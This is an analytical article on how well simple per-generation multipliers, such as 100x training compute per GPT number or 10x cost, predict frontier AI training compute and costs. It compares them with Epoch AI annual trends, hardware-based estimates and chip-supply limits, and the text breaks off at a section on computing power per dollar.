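# How reliable are simple per-generation multipliers for predicting frontier training costs?

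## What the multipliers claim and what a training cost includes

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their day, and most of them are large language models. To train one, a company uses thousands of specialised chips to process enormous amounts of text and other data for weeks or months. At each step, the chips slightly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The cost of training has risen very quickly. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the chips and electricity used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $4,000 in 2019, and those for xAI's Grok 4 about $500 million in 2025.

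Investors, regulators and safety researchers want to know how much computation and money the next leading model will take. Companies rarely publish either figure, so forecasters often multiply the last model's figure by a fixed number. This per-generation multiplier is the factor by which computation, energy or dollars supposedly grow from one named model generation to the next, for instance from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

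### The rules in circulation

The best-known rule is that each whole number in OpenAI's GPT series represents about 100 times the training compute of the number before. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers) in the final training run, which produces the released model. It excludes the experiments and failed runs before that.

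The rule comes from inside OpenAI. In annotated notes on a recorded conversation among the GPT-4.5 team, Lockwood transcribes a remark about the "convention of each major number of GPT as a 100x increment". In the same conversation, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, describes GPT-4.5 as an attempt at another tenfold jump. This fits the convention, since two half-number steps of tenfold each make a hundredfold increase.

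The word "convention" suggests that OpenAI may pick a model's number based on its compute. If so, the rule is partly about naming and holds only as long as OpenAI keeps to it. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a report for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, likewise describe a hundredfold increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as a goal of OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) treats the factor of 100 as OpenAI's historical pattern, with GPT-5 as the exception.

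The dollar rule multiplies training cost by ten each generation, and its usual source is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In a 2024 interview covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars*, Amodei said that the models of the time cost around $100 million each and that he expected models costing around $1 billion soon. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he gave the same progression, from $100 million to $1 billion to $10 billion. Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, quotes an illustration in which the tenfold increase takes only a year, with a company training a $100 million model in 2023 and a $1 billion model in 2024.

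These are round numbers given in conversation, and Amodei attached a tolerance of "factor two or three" to the first of them. If the costs at both ends of a step could be off by a factor of three in either direction, a nominal tenfold increase could be anything from 1.1-fold to 90-fold. Amodei also did not say what kind of cost he meant, which matters about as much as the tolerance.

Researchers who fit trends to many models prefer to express growth per year rather than per generation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on November 5, 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and training costs by a factor of 3.5 a year. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for the compute figure. For a broader set of notable models going back to 2010, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that compute has grown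 by a factor of 4.4 a year. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) covers 41 models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at their release, and finds that costs have grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

### Converting between generations and years

A per-generation multiplier and an annual growth factor describe the same growth only once somebody says how long a generation lasts. If the multiplier is m and the generation takes T years, then

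annual growth factor = m^(1/T)

and, going the other way, an annual factor g compounds to g^T over a generation. A hundredfold step over two years is 100^(1/2), or 10 times a year. Over three years it is 100^(1/3), or about 4.6 times a year. The tenfold dollar rule is 10 times a year if a generation lasts one year, 3.2 if it lasts two and 2.2 if it lasts three.

So the hundredfold rule is incomplete as a forecast. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, about 2.8 years apart. A hundredfold increase over that period is 5.2 times a year, almost exactly Epoch AI's trend. The rule and the trend give different forecasts when the gap between releases changes, as the table shows.

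| Trend | Annual growth factor | Growth over two years | Growth over three years | Years needed to match the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute, frontier language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5 | 25 | 125 | 2.9 (for 100 times) |
| Training compute, notable models since 2010 (Epoch AI) | 4.4 | 19 | 85 | 3.1 (for 100 times) |
| Training cost, November 2026 dashboard (Epoch AI) | 3.5 | 12 | 43 | 1.8 (for 10 times) |
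| Training cost since 2016 (Cottier and colleagues) | 2.4 | 5.8 | 14 | 2.6 (for 10 times) |

A forecaster who expects a new GPT number after two years and multiplies by 100 will overshoot the trend of 5 times a year by a factor of four. The natural way to score such a miss is the log error, the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and outcome. In base 10, a forecast four times too high has a log error of +0.6 and one four times too low has −0.6. Ordinary subtraction penalizes an overestimate much more than an underestimate that is off by the same factor. If a model costs $100 million, a forecast of $1 billion misses by $900 million and a forecast of $10 million misses by only $90 million, though both are wrong by a factor of ten.

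### How outsiders estimate training compute

Checking a compute multiplier requires knowing the training compute of two models. Developers have not published this figure for most recent frontier models, so outsiders have to estimate it, mainly in one of two ways.

One is to count the operations. A language model reads its training data as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

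The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. The formula counts only "active" parameters because a mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks of parameters ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. Where a developer discloses the inputs, the formula works well. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, it yields 3.8×10^25 FLOP. *Compute-intensive models*, a public table of Epoch AI's estimates, records that Meta's own paper gives the same total.

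The alternative is to start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for how many operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak a training run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to the methods behind its database, puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when the inputs are available, because utilisation is usually a guess. Peak speed also depends on the number format, since the same chip runs faster with less precise numbers. Epoch AI counts an operation as one FLOP whatever the format.

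GPT-4 is the standard worked example. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, does the sum both ways. Counting operations, with 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens:

6 × (2.8×10^11) × (1.3×10^13) ≈ 2.2×10^25 FLOP

From the hardware, with 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running for 90 days at 33% utilisation, and a peak speed of 3.12×10^14 FLOP per second:

25,000 × 7.8 million seconds × (3.12×10^14) × 0.33 ≈ 2.0×10^25 FLOP

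Only two of these inputs, the factor of 6 and the chip's peak speed, are public knowledge. The parameter count, token count, number of chips, length of the run and utilisation all come from second-hand reports that OpenAI has not confirmed. Much of this information comes from a SemiAnalysis report by Patel and Wong, whose details leaked in July 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), the leaked details described GPT-4 as having about 1.8 trillion parameters in total, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of them active at a time. Two experts account for 222 billion of the roughly 280 billion parameters active per token, so the parts of the model that every token passes through would have to supply the other 58 billion or so. Using the full 1.8 trillion in the formula would give 1.4×10^26 FLOP, more than six times too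 much.

The hardware reports don't quite agree with each other either. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, give about 20,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days and a total of 2.15×10^25 FLOP. Those figures imply utilisation of about 40–44%, well above the 33% in the other calculation.

The two methods give results within a tenth of each other. This agreement would be strong evidence if the inputs came from independent sources, but the token count and at least one version of the chip count come from the same research firm, with Patel as an author both times. As a third check, tmychow multiplies GPT-3's training compute by 100 because that is the usual step between GPT numbers. This check assumes the hundredfold rule, so its result can't be used as evidence for the rule.

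Epoch AI's central estimate of GPT-4's training compute is 2.1×10^25 FLOP. *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90% interval from 8.2×10^24 to 4.4×10^25 and labels the entry "Speculative", which in Epoch AI's general scheme allows for an error of up to 31 times in either direction. A fair reading is that the true figure is near 2×10^25 FLOP, probably within a factor of two or three.

When there are not even leaks to go on, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models needed to reach similar scores. When Epoch AI tested this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the compute used for that work also affects their scores.

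That exception points to several quantities that a FLOP total for one training run does not capture, and the vocabulary for them is fairly settled:

- Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Post-training covers the later stages that shape its behaviour and reasoning, such as reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and training reinforces what succeeds.
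- Inference-time compute is the computation a finished model spends when it answers, including any long reasoning.
- Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. It improves as they find better methods.
- Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If methods have become four times as efficient since then, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 4×10^25.
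- A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or safety policy applies. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25 FLOP, and the 90% interval for GPT-4 starts just below it.

### From computation to dollars

Compute multipliers turn into cost multipliers through one identity:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation) × price per chip-second

The division gives the number of chip-seconds the run needs, and the last term converts them to dollars. With the hardware figures above, GPT-4 needed about 1.9×10^11 chip-seconds, or 54 million chip-hours. The run would cost $54 million at an assumed price of $1 per chip-hour and $108 million at $2.

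Peak speed and price belong together. Price-performance is the computing power a dollar of chip spending buys, and as long as the price of a chip-second follows the price of chips, the cost of a run is proportional to training compute ÷ (utilisation × price-performance). The growth rates then obey the same relation. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, and Epoch AI found only a slight upward trend in it among 22 models with usable figures, so for a rough answer it drops out:

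cost growth ≈ compute growth ÷ price-performance growth

Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard gives all three quantities. Compute grows 5 times a year and price-performance 1.49 times a year, so cost should grow 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4 times a year. The dashboard's figure is 3.5. This match is only mildly reassuring, because Epoch AI does not explain on the dashboard how it arrived at 3.5 and may have used a similar division. The growth rates also cover different periods, since 2020 for compute and since 2023 for price-performance. Using the 4-to-6 interval for compute growth widens the estimate to between 2.7 and 4.0.

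The identity is more useful for catching combinations of trends that cannot be right. For example, combining the dashboard's 5-times compute trend with the 2.4-times cost trend from Cottier and colleagues implies that a dollar buys 2.1 times as much useful computation every year, far more than the dashboard's 1.49. Both trends come from the same institute, but they cover different years and different sets of models, so they don't belong in the same calculation.

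Under the two popular rules, one generation brings 100 times the compute for 10 times the dollars, so computation has to become ten times cheaper per generation. At the recent chip trend, in which price-performance improves 1.49 times a year, that takes 5.8 years. In a three-year generation, price-performance improves only 3.3 times, and a hundredfold increase in compute costs about 30 times as much. Both rules can hold if "generation" means something different in each. In Amodei's one-year illustration, ten times the dollars buys about 15 times the compute, which is a little over half a GPT number. But anyone who applies both rules to the step from one GPT number to the next is assuming that prices will fall faster than the recent chip trend.

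### Four meanings of "cost"

The price of a chip-second still depends on who is paying and for what. People regularly use "training cost" to mean any of four quantities.

Amortised cost is the value the hardware loses while the run occupies it, plus the cost of energy. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year, because newer chips make older ones less valuable. The cloud rental price is what the same chip-hours would cost at a cloud provider's public rates. Capital cost is the full price of buying the cluster used for the run. The whole development budget also includes the experiments, failed attempts and evaluations around the final training run, and the pay of the researchers and engineers.

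A hypothetical cluster shows how much these differ. Suppose a company buys 20,000 new chips at $40,000 each, including servers and networking, and trains one model on them for 100 days, using 48 million chip-hours. Each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Kind of cost | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
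| Amortised cost | About 9% of the hardware's value ($71 million), plus $5 million of electricity | $76 million |
| Cloud rental price | 48 million chip-hours at an assumed $3 | $144 million |
| Whole development budget | Twice the amortised cost, to cover experiments, plus $100 million for staff | $252 million |
| Capital cost | 20,000 chips at $40,000 | $800 million |

The model and the FLOP are the same in every row. The invented prices are in line with what Cottier and colleagues found for real models. Cloud prices were on average about twice the amortised costs, and capital costs were one to two orders of magnitude higher than the amortised costs. For GPT-4, they estimate an amortised cost of $40 million and a hardware acquisition cost of $800 million.

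In the invented case, capital cost is 10.5 times amortised cost. A forecaster who compares an amortised figure for the last model with a capital figure for the next one will therefore see a tenfold "generation" even if costs have not grown. This mistake is easy to make because news reports seldom say which kind of cost they mean.

Capital cost also grows somewhat differently from amortised cost, because it depends on how long the run lasts. If the company in the example trained for 200 days, 10,000 chips would do the same work, so the capital cost would halve to $400 million while the amortised cost stayed roughly the same. Capital cost should therefore grow more slowly than amortised cost when runs get longer each year. Cottier and colleagues cite training times growing 1.2 times a year, which would reduce their growth rate of 2.4 times a year for amortised cost to 2.0 for capital cost.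 Their direct estimate for capital cost was 2.5. They attribute the discrepancy to the different models in the two samples, which gives some idea of how sensitive these growth rates are to the choice of models.

The development budget is the hardest of the four to estimate from outside the company. Its main component is R&D compute, which is all the computation a company uses to develop models. Besides final runs, Epoch AI includes experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation and unreleased models in this total. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. For the four models they studied closely, staff pay including equity made up 29–49% of the amortised development cost. Even this budget excludes data centre buildings and the cost of acquiring training data.

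Company-wide spending is a broader measure still. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These rates cover a company's entire computing bill, so although they resemble the growth rates for training costs, the cost of a single run need not follow them. In the clearest case, Epoch AI judges that GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

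## Training compute from one model generation to the next

OpenAI has released six models with a whole number after "GPT", so there are five steps for testing the hundredfold rule. The table also includes GPT-4.5, because much of the dispute about GPT-5 depends on the size of that half-step. Gaps are measured from one release to the next. Every compute figure from GPT-4 onwards is an outside estimate, and the figures for GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 are worked out below from reports about hardware.

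| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Ratio to previous whole number | Years between | Annual growth factor | How firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 8×10^19 | – | – | – | OpenAI's own figure; some outside estimates are four times lower |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 10^21 | 12 | 0.68 | 39 | Rough, could be off several times |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.14×10^23 | 310 | 1.28 | 90 | OpenAI's own figure |
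| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 67 | 2.79 | 4.5 | Within a factor of two or three |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.6×10^26 | 12 | 1.96 | 3.6 | Rival estimate four times lower |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably below GPT-4.5 | Under 12 | 2.40 | Under 2.9 | An upper bound only |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 8×10^26 | Over 3 | 1.07 | Over 2.8 | Could be off about fourfold either way |

GPT-3's entry is the most reliable because OpenAI published the total in the paper that introduced the model, and 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens gives the same number. For GPT-1, OpenAI reported 0.96 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day, so this is 8.3×10^19 FLOP.

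The compute figure for GPT-2 is closer to a guess, because OpenAI didn't say how many times the model went through its training text. One pass of a 1.5-billion-parameter model over roughly 10 billion tokens takes 9×10^19 FLOP, so a total of 10^21 FLOP would mean about eleven passes. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the slowdown in model size, relies on a similar total when it equates 10^27 FLOP with a million GPT-2 runs.

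With these figures, the first three steps multiplied training compute by about 12, 310 and 67, so none was very close to 100. The rule is more accurate as an average. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, training compute grew about 250,000-fold, an average of about 63-fold per step. If GPT-1 took only 2×10^19 FLOP, as the lower outside estimates suggest, the average is almost exactly 100-fold. The rule is therefore a decent summary of 2018 to 2023, but a forecaster who applied it to any single step could have been off by a factor of three or more.

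The time between generations also grew. GPT-2 came eight months after GPT-1, and GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3. The annual growth factor for training compute fell from somewhere between 39 and 90 to 4.5. The per-generation multiplier stayed roughly constant only because OpenAI waited longer between generations.

Even the 4.5 depends on the dates used. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022 and that OpenAI then held it back for six months. Measured from GPT-3's publication to that August, the growth is 6.8 times a year. That figure is somewhat too high, since GPT-3 must also have finished training some time before OpenAI published it.

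### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Two methods give different estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute. Epoch AI's table of large models lists 6.4×10^25 FLOP, only three times the figure for GPT-4, and groups GPT-4.5 with models whose compute Epoch AI infers from benchmark scores.

In a separate analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI works from the hardware instead, on the ground that there is more evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and schedule than about its FLOP. It assumes 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, partly on the basis of satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. Epoch AI uses these inputs to estimate a cost, but they also give a FLOP total. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9×10^14 FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give 1.2×10^26 FLOP and the high ends 5.6×10^26. The middle, taken geometrically,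 is

63,000 chips × 10.5 million seconds × (9.9×10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 2.6×10^26

This is about 12 times GPT-4's training compute, close to the tenfold increase that Tootoonchian said the team was aiming for. The hardware figure is probably better, because estimating compute from benchmarks assumes that a model performs about as well as its compute would suggest, and GPT-4.5 is the model most people cite as having performed worse than that.

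Only an upper bound is available for GPT-5's training compute. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more training compute than GPT-5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model for GPT-5. If GPT-4.5 took 2.6×10^26 FLOP, GPT-5 would have used less than 12 times as much compute as GPT-4, or less than three times as much if the lower estimate for GPT-4.5 is right.

Applying the hundredfold rule to GPT-4's 2.1×10^25 FLOP gives 2.1×10^27 FLOP for GPT-5. That is at least eight times too high based on the hardware estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, and at least 33 times too high based on the benchmark estimate.

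Forecasters who didn't take the rule literally also overshot. In *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?*, a small Manifold prediction market, traders before GPT-5's release put 81% on between 1.5×10^26 and 4×10^27 FLOP. Their median, estimated from the buckets, was around 7×10^26, a third of what the rule gives. One commenter started from xAI's Grok-3, applied a doubling time of five months and got about 10^27. Traders gave only 1.1% to the bucket below 5×10^25, which is about twice GPT-4's compute.

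### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI described the training run as its largest ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual type of AI chip) at its Stargate site in Texas. Brockman told Stratechery that it was OpenAI's first training run on that many GPUs, and declined to discuss the model's size or architecture. 吕 (2026), in the Chinese-language news report *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, cites Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, as saying that the pre-training itself used more than 100,000 GPUs.

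OpenAI has not disclosed the model's parameter count, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so outsiders can't count the training operations and have to start their estimate from the hardware. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified the chips as Grace Blackwell, the generation after the H100. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* at one point gives the number as 100,000 server racks rather than GPUs, which can't be right. At 72 GPUs per rack, that would be 7.2 million GPUs, with about twelve times the computing power of the largest known data centre.

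Nvidia's published peak for a Blackwell GPU of this type is about 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit format. OpenAI's launch reports give no length for the run, so take 90 days, about what GPT-4 needed, and 40% utilisation:

100,000 chips × 7.8 million seconds × (2.5×10^15) × 0.4 ≈ 7.8×10^26 FLOP

The number format, the length of the run and the utilisation could each move this a good deal:

| Change to the calculation | Result (FLOP) |
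| --- | --- |
| None | 7.8×10^26 |
| 8-bit format, which doubles the peak speed | 1.6×10^27 |
| 165 days instead of 90 | 1.4×10^27 |
| 25% utilisation instead of 40% | 4.9×10^26 |
| 15% utilisation | 2.9×10^26 |
| 8-bit format and 165 days | 2.9×10^27 |

The lower utilisation figures deserve some weight. In a comparison of final runs with total R&D compute, Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training but only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, during which the model spends much of its time generating answers. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", so some of the chip time probably went to reinforcement learning. A reasonable estimate of the training compute is about 10^27 FLOP, with 3×10^26 and 3×10^27 as outer limits.

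That makes GPT-6's training compute about 37 times GPT-4's, after three and a half years and two whole version numbers. The hundredfold rule predicts 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, or 2.1×10^29 FLOP, which is too high by a factor of about 270 (a log error of +2.4). At the outer limits of the estimate, the factor is still between 70 and 700, so no plausible run length or number format would make the forecast accurate.

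Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, made a much closer prediction. He told Transformer in 2025 that he expected no pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Astra either fell just short of 10^27 FLOP or passed it a few months before 2027.

### What the number on a model means

One could defend the rule by arguing that the models released as GPT-5 and GPT-6 didn't belong to the generations their names implied. This argument has some basis in OpenAI's naming practice. By the convention OpenAI staff described, a model with 12 times GPT-4's compute has too little to be called GPT-5, and OpenAI named one such model GPT-4.5.

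But a rule that holds by convention can't predict how much compute the next leading model will use, because it is a claim about what OpenAI will call a model once it exists. If GPT-5 had come out in November 2023, the earliest date many people expected it, a hundredfold step would have required training compute to grow nearly a thousandfold a year. The convention gives no reason to rule that out, because it doesn't specify how much time passes between generations.

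The whole-numbered GPT models may also be a biased sample. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably also an attempt at a model called GPT-5. If that is right, and OpenAI gives a run a whole number only if the step is large enough or the result good enough, then the whole-numbered models leave out the disappointing attempts, and their multipliers look more regular than OpenAI's actual record of scaling up. A rule fitted to GPT-1 through GPT-4 would be based on models selected in this way.

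This account is uncertain. Tootoonchian described GPT-4.5 as another tenfold jump, which fits a half-step that OpenAI had planned from the start. Under the strict convention, a tenfold run could not have become GPT-5, so either OpenAI had planned a much larger run or the team would have bent the convention for a good enough model. He made his remarks after the release, when the name was already settled, so we can't use them to tell which of these explanations is right.

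OpenAI has since stopped following the convention. It gave the name GPT-5 to a model that probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, and when Brockman called GPT-6 a "generational leap", he was referring to capability. Decimal versions also come quickly now. Epoch AI was testing a GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November 2026. Few people would take that name to mean that OpenAI had multiplied the largest run in its history by 2.5 in about ten weeks, which is what a factor of 100 per whole number would imply.

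Other companies' version numbers have no such convention behind them, and their multipliers are all over the place. These ratios come from the estimates in Epoch AI's table of large models:

| Developer | Step | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | Grok-2 to Grok-3 | 3.0×10^25 to 4.6×10^26 | 15 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4 | 1.6×10^25 to 1.5×10^26 | 9 |
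| Mistral | Large to Large 2 | 1.1×10^25 to 2.1×10^25 | 1.9 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B to Llama 4 Behemoth | 3.8×10^25 to 5.2×10^25 (preliminary) | 1.4 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.0×10^25 to 1.6×10^25 | 0.3 |

The Google row compares the top model of one product line with the middle model of the next. This is unfair to Google, but anyone who goes by version numbers will make the same comparison. Both Anthropic figures are weak, because Epoch AI infers the first from benchmark scores and marks the second as speculative, with a range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26 in its notes. None of the multipliers in the table is close to 100.

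### Fitted annual trends

Forecasts of training compute are more reliable when based on calendar time than on product names, although estimates of annual growth also vary. Researchers usually report these estimates as doubling times. If compute doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year.

OpenAI published the first well-known fit in 2018, in *AI and Compute*. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a growth of 11.5 times a year. The fit covered a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet, an image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go.

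Four years later, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, used many more models and found that training compute doubled about every six months in the deep-learning period, or fourfold growth per year. They also argued that a separate class of very large models appeared in late 2015, starting at 10 to 100 times the compute of other models. Within that class, compute doubled about every ten months, or 2.3-fold growth per year. A line through both classes rises faster than a line through the large models alone because it includes the jump between classes. OpenAI's line included this jump, since it started with AlexNet, which came before the large class existed, and ended with AlphaGo Zero, which belonged to it.

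In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. As of November 2026, its figure for frontier language models is a factor of 5 a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

As a rough test, the next table applies each rate to the gaps between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and between GPT-4 and GPT-6.

| Rule or trend | Annual growth factor | GPT-3 to GPT-4 (estimate: 67 times) | GPT-4 to GPT-6 (estimate: 37 times) |
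| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hundredfold rule | – | 100 | 10,000 |
| OpenAI, 2018 | 11.5 | 900 | 4,800 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all deep learning | 4 | 48 | 120 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large models only | 2.3 | 10 | 18 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 5 | 89 | 270 |

OpenAI's 2018 fit and both fits from Sevilla and colleagues came before GPT-4, so GPT-4's compute is a fair test of them. OpenAI's fit was 14 times too high, and the Sevilla fit for large models alone was more than six times too low. Their broader fit, in which compute grows fourfold a year, was off by a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI's 2026 trend also does well on this step, as expected, because its data include GPT-4.

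Over the longer gap, the fit for large models only comes closest, although it did badly before. It predicts half the estimated growth, while Epoch AI's current trend predicts about seven times the estimate. I wouldn't put much weight on this ranking, because it relies on a single company's flagship models, which don't represent the whole frontier.

Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, is a better check on the frontier as a whole. If training compute had grown fivefold each year from GPT-4, it would have reached 4.7×10^26 FLOP that month, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used 4.6×10^26. The frontier stayed almost exactly on trend because of xAI, while OpenAI fell behind.

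It is harder to tell whether anyone has kept up the trend since then. Extended to September 2026, the trend line reaches 5.6×10^27 FLOP, about seven times the estimate for Astra and twice the upper bound of that estimate. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, Epoch AI, 2026) notes in a footnote that there is little data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The recent end of the trend line therefore rests on few observations.

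### Which models count

The trend of 5 times a year describes the models with the most training compute, which are not always the best-performing ones. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied compute by 56 over the same period.

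A threefold increase over two and a half years is growth of at most 1.6 times a year. So two forecasters in March 2023 might both have asked how much compute frontier models would use in late 2025, but if one meant the largest run and the other meant a typical leading model, the correct answers differed by a factor of almost 20.

Epoch AI's table gives training compute estimates of 3.6×10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.4×10^25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3.8×10^25 for GPT-4o, all less than twice the estimate for GPT-4. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet figure is based on Anthropic's comments about the model's cost and could be anywhere from 1.1×10^25 to 10^26, so the small drop from Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weak evidence that compute fell. But even the top of that range is less than five times GPT-4's compute.

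This gap could close. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that cheap gains from post-training had temporarily made larger runs less attractive, and predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. If the hardware estimates above are right, GPT-6 used about three times as much.

### Whether there are enough chips

A hundredfold step every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold a year if training runs don't get longer or use a larger share of the available chips. Transformer reported that You considered this unrealistic. He thought a step every three years might be feasible, though it would still require about fivefold growth a year.

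Chip production is growing more slowly than either. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, down from roughly 6 in 2023. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes five years.

OpenAI had already reached this limit by the time of GPT-5. GPT-4 used about 25,000 A100s for three months. An H100 is roughly equivalent to three A100s, so the 100-fold increase required by the rule would have taken about 800,000 H100s for three months. By You's estimate, OpenAI had only around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

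Under the rule, training GPT-6 would take more chips than the world had. A run of 2.1×10^29 FLOP over 90 days at 40% utilisation would need 27 million Blackwell GPUs, which have the computing power of about 68 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of about 20 million H100s. If that total grows 2.6 times in 2026, it will reach 52 million.

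The annual trend is at least physically possible. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s and could perform about 4.6×10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. A run on the trend line in September 2026 would occupy the whole site for about 110 days, or about half as long if it used 8-bit format.

The main reply to the supply argument is that the leading companies don't yet use most of the world's AI chips, so their computing power can grow faster than the total supply. You estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the operating supply at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled each year, from about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. You calls these numbers tentative, but he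 based the OpenAI figures on the data centre power capacity that the company disclosed.

How long the reply holds depends on the difference between the two growth rates. If a company has a share s of all computing power, and its capacity grows by a factor a each year while the world's grows by b, it needs every chip in the world after

t = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(a/b) years

If OpenAI had 12.5% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 and the world total grows 2.6 times a year, OpenAI can't sustain tenfold annual growth for long. At that rate, which the hundredfold rule needs for a two-year generation, it would own or rent every AI chip on Earth by the middle of 2027. At fivefold growth it would get there in early 2029, and at fourfold growth in late 2030. Its rivals want chips too, so the real limit comes sooner. In You's illustration, two companies start with 20% between them, grow a third faster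 than the world total, and reach about 80% in five years.

A company can also devote more of its chips to a single run. Astra's 100,000 Blackwell GPUs provide about as much compute as 250,000 H100s, or 15% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. According to one estimate in Transformer's article, OpenAI uses 44% of its compute to serve customers. If all the rest went into one run, the run could be nearly four times as large. But this would stop every experiment for three months, and if training compute grows fivefold a year, the increase would equal less than one year of growth.

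Once the leading companies have taken most of the chip supply, their growth has to come from new chips. You calculates that, even allowing for better chips, keeping up fourfold growth would then require the industry's capital spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. He thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

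## Computing power per dollar

Forecasters usually assume that price-performance improves by a fixed percentage a year. But the price a developer pays for one FLOP depends on several things that change separately:

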